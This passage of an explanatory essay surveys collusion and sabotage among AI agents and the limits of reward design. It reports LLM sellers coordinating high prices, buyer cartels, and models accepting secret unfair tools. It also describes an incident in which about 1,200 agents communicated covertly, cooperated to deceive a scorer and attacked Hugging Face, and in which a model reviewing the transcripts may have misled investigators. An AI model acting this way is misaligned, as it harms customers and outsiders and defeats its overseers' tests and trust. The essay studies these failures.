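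Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues told two copies of GPT-4 that their top priority was to maximise their users' long-run profit. The agents kept notes and saw prices and their own sales from up to 100 past periods. They didn't know the demand formula or that their competitor was a machine, and they could not send messages. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

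The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One version repeated that profit mattered and warned against actions that would undermine it. The other invited risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but much higher under the one that repeated the profit goal. Under that version, total profits came close to the highest possible, and some sellers charged more than a monopolist would. A user could easily choose between these wordings without expecting any effect on customers. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with the newer GPT-5.2 and with sellers that used different algorithms. They found similar behaviour in auctions, where bidders collude by keeping their bids low.

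Concern about price wars in the agents' notes was part of the reason for their high prices. The researchers went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. The new price was substantially higher. Notes about undercutting lowered the price instead. This shows that such notes can change prices, but not how much of the usual markup they explain. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

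Anthropic ran a similar pricing game in 2026 with three to eight sellers, each maximising its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One explained in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", using "everyone" to mean the sellers and not their customers. Without the channel, the sellers used a public list to match one another's prices exactly. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because identical sellers competing fiercely would also charge the same price, though that price would be barely above 10.

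### Buyers who hold back

Buyers can collude too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Google's Gemini chose how much of a good to buy. They played a Cournot game, in which the total quantity the players choose determines the price. Here the price per unit equals the total quantity X, so an agent that values each unit at 15 and buys x units gets 15x − xX.

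With two agents, the Nash equilibrium is 5 units each, at a price of 10. Together, the agents would do best by buying 3.75 units each, which lowers the price to 7.5. In one ten-round game, both started at 5. One agent cut its purchases to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other had matched it by round 5. When the researchers made one agent buy more, the other retaliated, then cooperated again once the first cut back. Cooperation weakened as the last round approached.

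Yao and colleagues call 3.75 units per buyer the social optimum, but they count only the buyers' payoffs. If the price reflects the cost of supplying one more unit, the supplier's gain is half the price times the quantity. When the buyers cooperate, that gain falls from 50 to 28.1, a loss of 21.9, while the two buyers together gain 6.25. The buyers cooperate successfully within the game, but they do so as a cartel at the supplier's expense.

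The instructions explain much of this behaviour. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff reached the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their purchases slowly and reached different outcomes. In a related bidding game, the sample instructions for cooperative play explained how low bids would benefit everyone and advised agents to punish anyone who exploited them. These agents were following advice to collude, whereas the sellers tested by Fish and colleagues were given no such advice.

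In groups of more than two, Yao and colleagues' agents cooperated only if they could see each agent's purchases, not just the total. Collusion is also less stable when agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that in pricing games between DeepSeek-R1 agents, high prices were harder to sustain when the agents were unequally patient. An agent that puts less weight on later profits has more to gain from cutting its price today. Real sellers will differ in such ways more than copies of one model do, so experiments with identical agents probably exaggerate how easily collusion would arise in a market.

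### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market predates language-model sellers. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations as they adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only after both had adopted it.

We would expect this pattern from collusion. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or cut costs, a lone adopter should have benefited too. But we can't tell from prices and margins how the software arrived at them. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's did, or a supplier may have designed them to follow a competitor's price. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so pairs in which both did may have differed from the rest in other ways. And the result concerns an older kind of software, so it can't show how language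 models would price petrol.

### Secret tools

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models the means to collude and recorded whether they accepted, whereas the sellers in the experiments above worked out how to coordinate on their own. One tool was a private channel to a partner, and the other gave both partners secret advice on how to play. The models could refuse without a penalty, and the standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Four models played together in either Cleanup, the game of apples and a polluted river, or Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's bluffs.

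Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that this was unfair. The other two always refused, but their refusals depended on how the offer was worded.

| Model | Tools described as unfair | Private channel, neutral wording | Secret advice, neutral wording | Fair tools open to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 90% | 100% |
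| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 49% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B distinguished fair tools from tools described as unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down help that was available to every player, then accepted a secret advantage when nobody called it unfair, so its refusals are poor evidence of a concern for fairness. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the secret advantage when it wasn't called unfair. But this is a milder failing, because a private channel to a partner is ordinary in many kinds of work.

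An alliance also needed the partner's consent. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret advice, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. When Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models keep playing with the tools, the partners coordinated against the others and created lasting score gaps. Some of this coordination came from following instructions, since the secret advice in Liar's Bar included an instruction that partners not challenge each other.

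### Is price coordination a fair reading of the goal?

An agent in a simulated market is told to maximise profit, has no rule against coordinating prices and has no real customers to harm. When it keeps prices high, it is arguably doing what the user asked. Human sellers who match a competitor's price without any agreement may not be breaking the law either. On this view, the experiments show competent play rather than misconduct, because the agents broke no rule they were given.

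The objection is strong against experiments whose instructions recommend cooperation, such as the one by Yao and colleagues, but weaker against Fish and colleagues' experiment. A shop owner would plausibly give a real pricing agent much the same instructions, also without mentioning the law. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have already adopted generative AI for pricing. Buyers pay the higher price even if the agent interpreted its instructions reasonably. The company also remains responsible. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

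Zeng and Rudzicz's results also suggest that the profit goal is only part of the explanation. When they removed the instruction to maximise points and survival and offered the unfair tools again, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice dropped from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%, so the goal mattered a great deal for these models. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel, and the eight models with downloadable weights behaved exactly as before. The models could not have misunderstood what they were accepting, since the offer described the harm to others. Although players of a bluffing game agree to be lied to by their opponents, they have not agreed to face two opponents who are secretly partners.

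Neither these experiments nor the vending tests show how models would treat real outsiders, but in a July 2026 incident the outsider was a real company.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The agents worked together on ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

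This was collusion in both senses of the definition, since it harmed an outsider and defeated the purpose of the test. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but such doubts rarely stopped the others.

Some agents also ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chance of passing. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but it agreed after its peers urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of AI at Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. The sacrifice was for the good of the agents, and some of the harm fell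 on Hugging Face.

Researchers disagree about why agents trained to earn reward would give any up. One explanation is that OpenAI trained them with a shared reward. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.3 expected passes and the others would gain 2, so running the experiment would increase a reward based on the group's total but reduce one based only on the agent's own result. An agent trained on group totals might keep making such sacrifices in a test that scores each agent separately.

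The other explanation, noted by Wijk and colleagues, is that agents may have taken requests and assignments from other agents as instructions. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective," when it first promised to run a risky experiment. It later tried to delay, but seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin similarly suggests that models trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated pressure. Rubin also considers shared rewards and the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing as possible causes, and treats all three explanations as hypotheses.

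Many of the sacrifices can't decide between the explanations because the agents thought they had nothing to lose. They had seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. An agent with no chance of passing gives up nothing by volunteering, so even a purely self-interested one might do so if asked. (The agents were wrong about this. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so some of them gave up a pass they could have had.)

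The more informative cases give mixed evidence of obedience. Recruiters' pressure changed some agents' minds, which fits obedience. But the first volunteers for one series of experiments came forward before any recruiter was active, and some reasoned that the results would help only their peers. The agent that had proposed those experiments withdrew its own experiment at the last moment because the risk to its score outweighed the likely benefit. It seems to have weighed its own interest against the group's rather than simply obeyed.

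OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the unauthorised communication to training with an official tool for working with other agents. Models learned that collaborating was useful, and in rare cases they began to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off, which further training reinforced. This explains why the agents cooperated so readily, but not why some lowered their own scores. The explanation doesn't require a shared reward, because an agent can raise its own score by trading answers with others. OpenAI used a shared reward for its Dota team years earlier, but that isn't evidence of how it trained these models, and Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover training.

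The inquiry's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found the model unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by using agents that still have a good chance of passing. It would vary how many peers a sacrifice would help and how firmly another agent asks for it. If shared rewards are responsible, agents should volunteer more often when more peers would benefit, even if nobody asks. If obedience is responsible, a firm request should work even when the sacrifice would help no one.

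## Can an objective rule out sabotage?

A fine for blocking led one harvester to loosen its neighbour's belt instead, and an agreement to share 30% of the crates stopped both acts but not theft. To rule out sabotage altogether, an objective would have to distinguish it from all other acts that leave others worse off. Under the working definition, an act is sabotage if the agent chose it because it lowers another agent's result or ability to act. To apply this definition, a designer has to know why the agent acted and what would have happened otherwise, and can't learn either from a count of crates.

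### Two accounts of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm of an action is

h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, each y* is an outcome the default action might have produced, and U measures how well off the affected person is. P(y*) is the probability of y*, given everything that happened. The formula counts only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default, so a benefit to one patient doesn't cancel harm to another.

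Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. The first treatment harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the treatments, while one that maximises survival minus λh, where h is the harm and λ is any positive number, chooses the first.

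Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition in 2022. In its simplest form, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a fixed standard and they would have been better off had the agent acted differently. Richens and colleagues object that this definition labels some harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple causal models, though they are defending their own account. If jamming cuts a neighbour's harvest from 5 crates a day to 3, the harm is 2 crates under Richens and colleagues' counterfactual account, but zero under the rival definition if the standard is 3 crates a day.

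### Five hard cases

When one of the three water sellers in the earlier example undercuts the agreed price by a cent, its rivals lose a total of $39 a day. The seller profits only because customers leave its rivals, much as a harvester profits from blocking only because its neighbour can't pick. Neither agent would gain from its act if nobody else lost anything, so checking whether it would still act in that case can't distinguish undercutting from blocking. But the rivals can match the new price, whereas a blocked harvester can't pick at all. Undercutting lowers the rivals' results without reducing their ability to act, so a ban on lowering others' results would ban competition. Pricing below cost is more suspicious. A seller that charges $1.40 for bottles that cost it $1.50 loses $9 a day on 90 bottles, which makes most sense if it expects its rivals to close.

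Agents can also damage a result by withholding information, with or without meaning to. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. Each agent had some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all shared favoured the worse option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although single agents with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. These agents had no apparent reason to want the group to fail, so their silence probably wasn't sabotage. The o3 agents that called information a bargaining chip withheld it on purpose, but a log of each agent's messages might look the same in both cases.

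A harvester that stops in the barn's only doorway may be waiting for its truck or trying to keep its neighbour out. The designer could test this by rerunning the day in a simulator without the neighbour. If the harvester still stops there, the neighbour's delay was a side effect. If it drives on, it had stopped because of the neighbour, though perhaps only to avoid a collision.

Removing a player that is exhausting a shared stock is sabotage under the working definition, even if the whole group benefits. The target may benefit too. Suppose a machine would pick 8 crates this week and strip the orchard, leaving nothing to pick next week. If another machine keeps it out for half of this week, it picks 4 crates this week and 5 next week. It is 4 crates worse off after one week but 1 crate better off after two. A ban on sabotage would rule out such removals, so the designer has to decide whether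 the aim is to prevent attacks or to preserve the stock.

In the last case, a harvester notices that its neighbour's belt is about to snap and does nothing. The neighbour brings in nothing instead of 3 crates. If the harvester's reward is the difference between their scores, doing nothing raises that reward by 3, so the harvester has the same motive as a saboteur. Most people don't expect competitors to maintain each other's equipment, but they might expect a warning if the belt could injure someone.

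Whether the counterfactual account finds harm in these cases depends on the default action and on when somebody measures the result.

| Act | Harm if the default is | No harm if the default is |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting a price | Keeping the agreed price | Charging the lower price |
| Withholding a fact | Sharing it | Staying silent |
| Standing in a doorway | Leaving it clear | Staying put |
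| Removing an overpicker | Leaving it alone, measured after one week | Leaving it alone, measured after two weeks |
| Letting a belt snap | Warning the neighbour | Doing nothing |

Under the formula, an agent that takes the default action always causes zero harm, whatever happens to the others. The designer therefore decides what counts as fair by choosing the default, and can't derive that choice from the payoffs. The rival account's standard can't be derived from the payoffs either. Undercutting harms the other water sellers if each is entitled to its usual $19.50 a day, but not if no seller is entitled to any profit.

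### The case for "no"

These cases support the first step in an argument that no reward rule can rule out sabotage:

1. The same act can be sabotage in one setting and fair in another.
2. A reward rule counts only what somebody records.
3. A capable agent finds whatever profitable harm the rule leaves unpriced.
4. A finite list of penalties therefore leaves gaps that such an agent will use.

Each step has a reply, and the replies differ in what they require of the designer.

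### Removing the harmful action

If no machine can jam, the designer doesn't have to decide when jamming is fair. Removing an action works regardless of the agent's motive or how hard it optimises, so it is the most dependable remedy when the action has no legitimate use.

Many harmful actions also have legitimate uses. In the harvest game, disabling the beam left the agents with no way to restrain overpicking, and the harvest became less sustainable. A harvester that can't enter a doorway can't block it, but it can't deliver fruit either. The designer could forbid it to enter while another machine is there, but Ritz and colleagues point out that such restrictions may prevent collisions at a shared exit without teaching agents to coordinate. The agents can then deadlock, each waiting for the others.

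Language-model agents are harder to restrict because their tools are general. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, agents used their control of the shared machine to disable one another's accounts. Even if the designer had withheld the power to change accounts, an agent that could replace a running program could still have replaced a rival's version of it. Giving each agent its own machine would have prevented the sabotage, but only one version could run in the end, so someone would still have had to choose the language.

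### Work that nobody records

Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) retell the earlier paper's example of a teacher in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Pay based on test scores would encourage the teacher to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better.

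Suppose a harvester works ten hours a day and picks a crate an hour. It can also clear a path it shares with its neighbour. The first hour of clearing saves the neighbour 3 crates, the second saves 2, and further hours save nothing. Nobody records who cleared the path.

| Reward | Hours picking | Hours clearing | Crates gained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a request to clear the path | 8 | 2 | 13 |
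| Per crate picked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Larger amount per crate, which brings overtime | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Even with overtime, paying for crates produces less than a fixed reward. But a fixed reward works only if the harvester is willing to do what it is asked without earning more for it, as teachers usually are. It won't work for an agent trained from scratch, because a constant reward gives the agent no reason to do anything. A language model is more like a teacher, because its earlier training has made it somewhat willing to help.

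When a reward can't be constant, the designer may still need to make it weaker than they could. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car whose designer can easily reward speed but can't reliably reward accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for speed would overwhelm the weak reward for accommodating them.

### Pricing effects instead of acts

A designer could try to answer the second premise by recording the neighbour's losses and charging a harvester for each lost crate. But measuring a loss requires comparing the neighbour's actual harvest with what it would have picked without interference, and the record contains only the actual harvest. Suppose the designer fines a harvester whenever its neighbour brings in fewer than 3 crates. On a frosty day, when the neighbour could only have picked 1, the harvester is fined even if it did nothing wrong. On a good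 day, it can sabotage the neighbour's harvest from 5 crates down to 3 without being fined.

Richens and colleagues prove that any objective calculated only from the circumstances, actions and outcomes that occurred will favour a needlessly harmful action under some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains afterwards. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have been at least as good for the affected person on average and would have caused less expected harm. The proof requires a default action and at least two others, and the best result of each must be better for the person than the worst result of any other. It covers one agent making one choice. The failure is guaranteed only for some change in the environment, so a rule based on outcomes may work well in an orchard that stays much the same.

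A badly designed penalty for an agent's effects can encourage interference. In another of their examples, an assistant manages $80 that Alice has invested and tries to limit how much her return varies. It never makes an available trade that is certain to add $10, and it may cancel the whole investment, because the objective treats ordinary market swings as if the assistant had caused them. A harvester similarly penalised for variation in its neighbour's harvest might keep the neighbour from picking at all.

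An objective that uses counterfactual harm avoids this mistake, and it can do so with little loss of benefit. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. But they had trial data and an obvious default, which was no drug. A designer of competing agents has to predict how every other agent would have responded to a different act, and has to decide what is fair in order to choose a default.

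Several agents can also cause the same loss. Suppose two harvesters block a third from opposite ends of its row, and either block would have been enough. Removing just one of them would not have helped the third, so the simple formula assigns no harm to either, even though the third harvests nothing. Richens and colleagues offer a more elaborate measure for complicated cases, but it requires a model of how each act leads to the result. Penalizing agents for their effects is therefore a good remedy where a simulator can replay events, but a much weaker one in a market where nobody can replay them.

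### When a reward cannot be gamed

The third premise is that a capable agent will find the gaps. A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when gaps must exist. It compares two reward functions, which we can take to be the designer's aim and the rule used in training. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions greater than one. The reward must depend only on what happens at the current step.

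Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under the two functions. The functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the two reward functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they put its policies in the same order. The theorem concerns stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A set of these policies is open if, for each policy in it, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities is in it too. The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the full set are equivalent on it.

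The set of all stationary policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose score is within some fixed positive distance of the best. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't remove the problem. A reward rule that gives harm slightly the wrong weight must therefore either rank every policy exactly as the designer would or rank some pair in the opposite order.

Suppose a harvester can share the orchard with its neighbour, block the neighbour or loosen the neighbour's belt. The designer wants to increase the joint harvest, and the reward rule treats both kinds of sabotage as equally bad.

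| Policy | Joint harvest | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always share | 6 | 3 |
| Always block | 4 | 2 |
| Always loosen the belt | 2.8 | 2 |
| Loosen the belt 90% of the time, otherwise share | 3.12 | 2.1 |

The reward never reverses the designer's order of the first three policies, but it doesn't distinguish blocking from loosening the belt. The fourth policy earns a higher reward than constant blocking but produces a lower joint harvest, so adding it makes the pair hackable. An agent that finds the best policy will still share, but one that starts by blocking could raise its reward and lower the harvest by switching to the fourth policy.

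Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent can use only a finite set of policies, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to the designer's aim without being equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of the theorem. The corrected condition is that if we plot each policy as a point, based on how often it is expected to take each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line.

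The designer still has to choose the right reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that should clean three equally important rooms and whose only choice is which rooms to clean. They show that a reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. A reward that leaves out one harm may therefore be safe even if leaving out several would not be.

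The theorem shows that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that learning will lead an agent from the better policy to the worse one, so it doesn't establish the third premise. The loss might also be tiny. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy's failure to reward valuable behaviour even if training would never have come across that behaviour. The theorem also assumes a single learner, so in a game it applies to one agent only while the others' policies stay fixed.

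Experiments suggest that agents often, but not always, find gaps in an objective. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and others deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings. Optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of the settings. A designer can't count on an agent missing a gap, but the word "whatever" makes the third premise too strong.

### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

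An agent that doesn't search for the highest possible reward is less likely to reach the policies that a rule misranks. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as typical human driving. An agent is hacking if it optimises a reward that correlates with the designer's aim under the base policy, but the true result is worse than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the earlier definition. An agent can therefore have a few misranked policies available and still do no worse than the people it learned from.

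A quantilizer, one of the alternatives that Skalse and colleagues mention, limits optimisation in a way that lets us calculate a maximum rate of sabotage. It ranks the behaviours of a base policy by reward and picks at random from the top share, such as the top tenth. If one in 1,000 of the base policy's days contains sabotage, the agent picks sabotage on at most one day in 100, even if all the sabotage days rank in the top tenth.

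The designer can do this without listing any harms, but needs a base policy that rarely contains them, which records of ruthless sellers wouldn't provide. A small risk also adds up, since ten machines working every day of the year could commit about 36 acts of sabotage. And a company that limits its own agent may lose customers to one that doesn't, which gives each company a reason to relax the limit. The reply works best when one designer controls all the agents.

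### Norms where the rules run out

Most contracts between people work even though they have gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people writing contracts can't foresee every circumstance, find it costly to negotiate and draft terms for those they do foresee, and can't always prove in court what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider errors in reward rules equally routine and largely unavoidable.

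Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the worker's contract contains implied terms from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase would expect to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

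They don't recommend giving a robot a fixed list of norms, because the list would be as incomplete as the contract. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients consider the vase sacred and believe breaking it would hurt their recovery. They conjecture that any robust solution must let agents consult norms outside their reward, as people do.

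OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies on judgment of this kind. Its revision of 29 October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which means more than literal obedience. The revision also adds a principle about following relevant social norms, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). But a model shouldn't secretly replace the user's judgment with its own view of what the user really wants.

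Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec with an instruction similar to the vending test's "whatever it takes". A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The example excludes lying from "any means" without a separate penalty for each possible lie.

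The revision also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless they are explicitly told otherwise. In the vending tests, Fable 5, an Anthropic model, excused a skipped payment by saying its customers were simulated. An OpenAI model that followed the Spec couldn't use that excuse without such an instruction.

However, OpenAI moved the general principle about controlling side effects from the level only it can change to one users can override. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. He also complains that several reasons already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The fee example has this weakness, since hardly anyone would defend inventing a death. An example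 about letting a rival's belt snap would be more useful.

Norms can cover unlisted cases better than any of the other replies can, but only if the model recognises the right norm and follows it even when breaking it would bring a higher reward. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' published specifications and their models' behaviour, and gives the example of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Further training on a reward that leaves out harm could also weaken norms a model already has.

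Faithfulness to the user may not protect a rival either, since the model isn't working for the rival. The model has to weigh its user's profit against harm to an outsider, and people disagree about how to do that when the harm comes from competition. The worker in the example also has a job and a reputation to protect, but Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Without those risks, a model's good conduct depends mostly on its training.

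A direct test would give a model pairs of situations with the same actions and payoffs but different norms. For example, the model could deceive an opponent in a bluffing game in one situation and deceive a supplier in the other. A model that applies norms well should behave differently in the two situations, but should not change its behaviour when only the wording differs.

### Letting an algorithm write the incentives

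If agents keep finding gaps, a designer could use a second learning system to keep adjusting the penalties and payments. In the AI Economist, by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a trained planner set their income taxes. The workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, and the planner learned to set taxes while they did this. This weakens the fourth premise, because the rule is no longer a fixed list. But the planner also needs a reward, and it can neglect any harm that this reward leaves out.

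One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by total output. For two harvesters with a and b crates, its measure of equality is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), so the product is twice the number of crates the poorer harvester has.

| Crates | Total | Equality | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

If the poorer machine jams the richer one's conveyor and reduces its harvest from 8 crates to 6, the planner's score doesn't change, so it would have no reason to prevent the sabotage, even though a fifth of the total harvest is lost. A planner scored on total output would try to prevent it, but would also prefer harvests of 8 and 2 crates to harvests of 3 and 3.

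Another approach is to ask the people affected what they prefer. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained a system to divide the proceeds of a group investment game in a way that human players would vote for. It compensated players who started with less and gave little to those who contributed little of what they had. Most players preferred its method to several standard ways of dividing the money.

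Later studies use other games and language models. In a 2025 study, Köster and colleagues trained a planner to maximise the total return to people who shared a limited resource. The planner learned to give defectors less for a while, which resembles removing an overpicker. The LLM Economist, also from 2025, uses a language model to propose taxes for workers simulated by language models, and judges the taxes by the workers' welfare.

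In all these systems, somebody still decides whose results or votes count. If the two harvesters that supply a village voted on a pricing rule, both would vote for the cartel, and the villagers who buy the fruit would have no vote.
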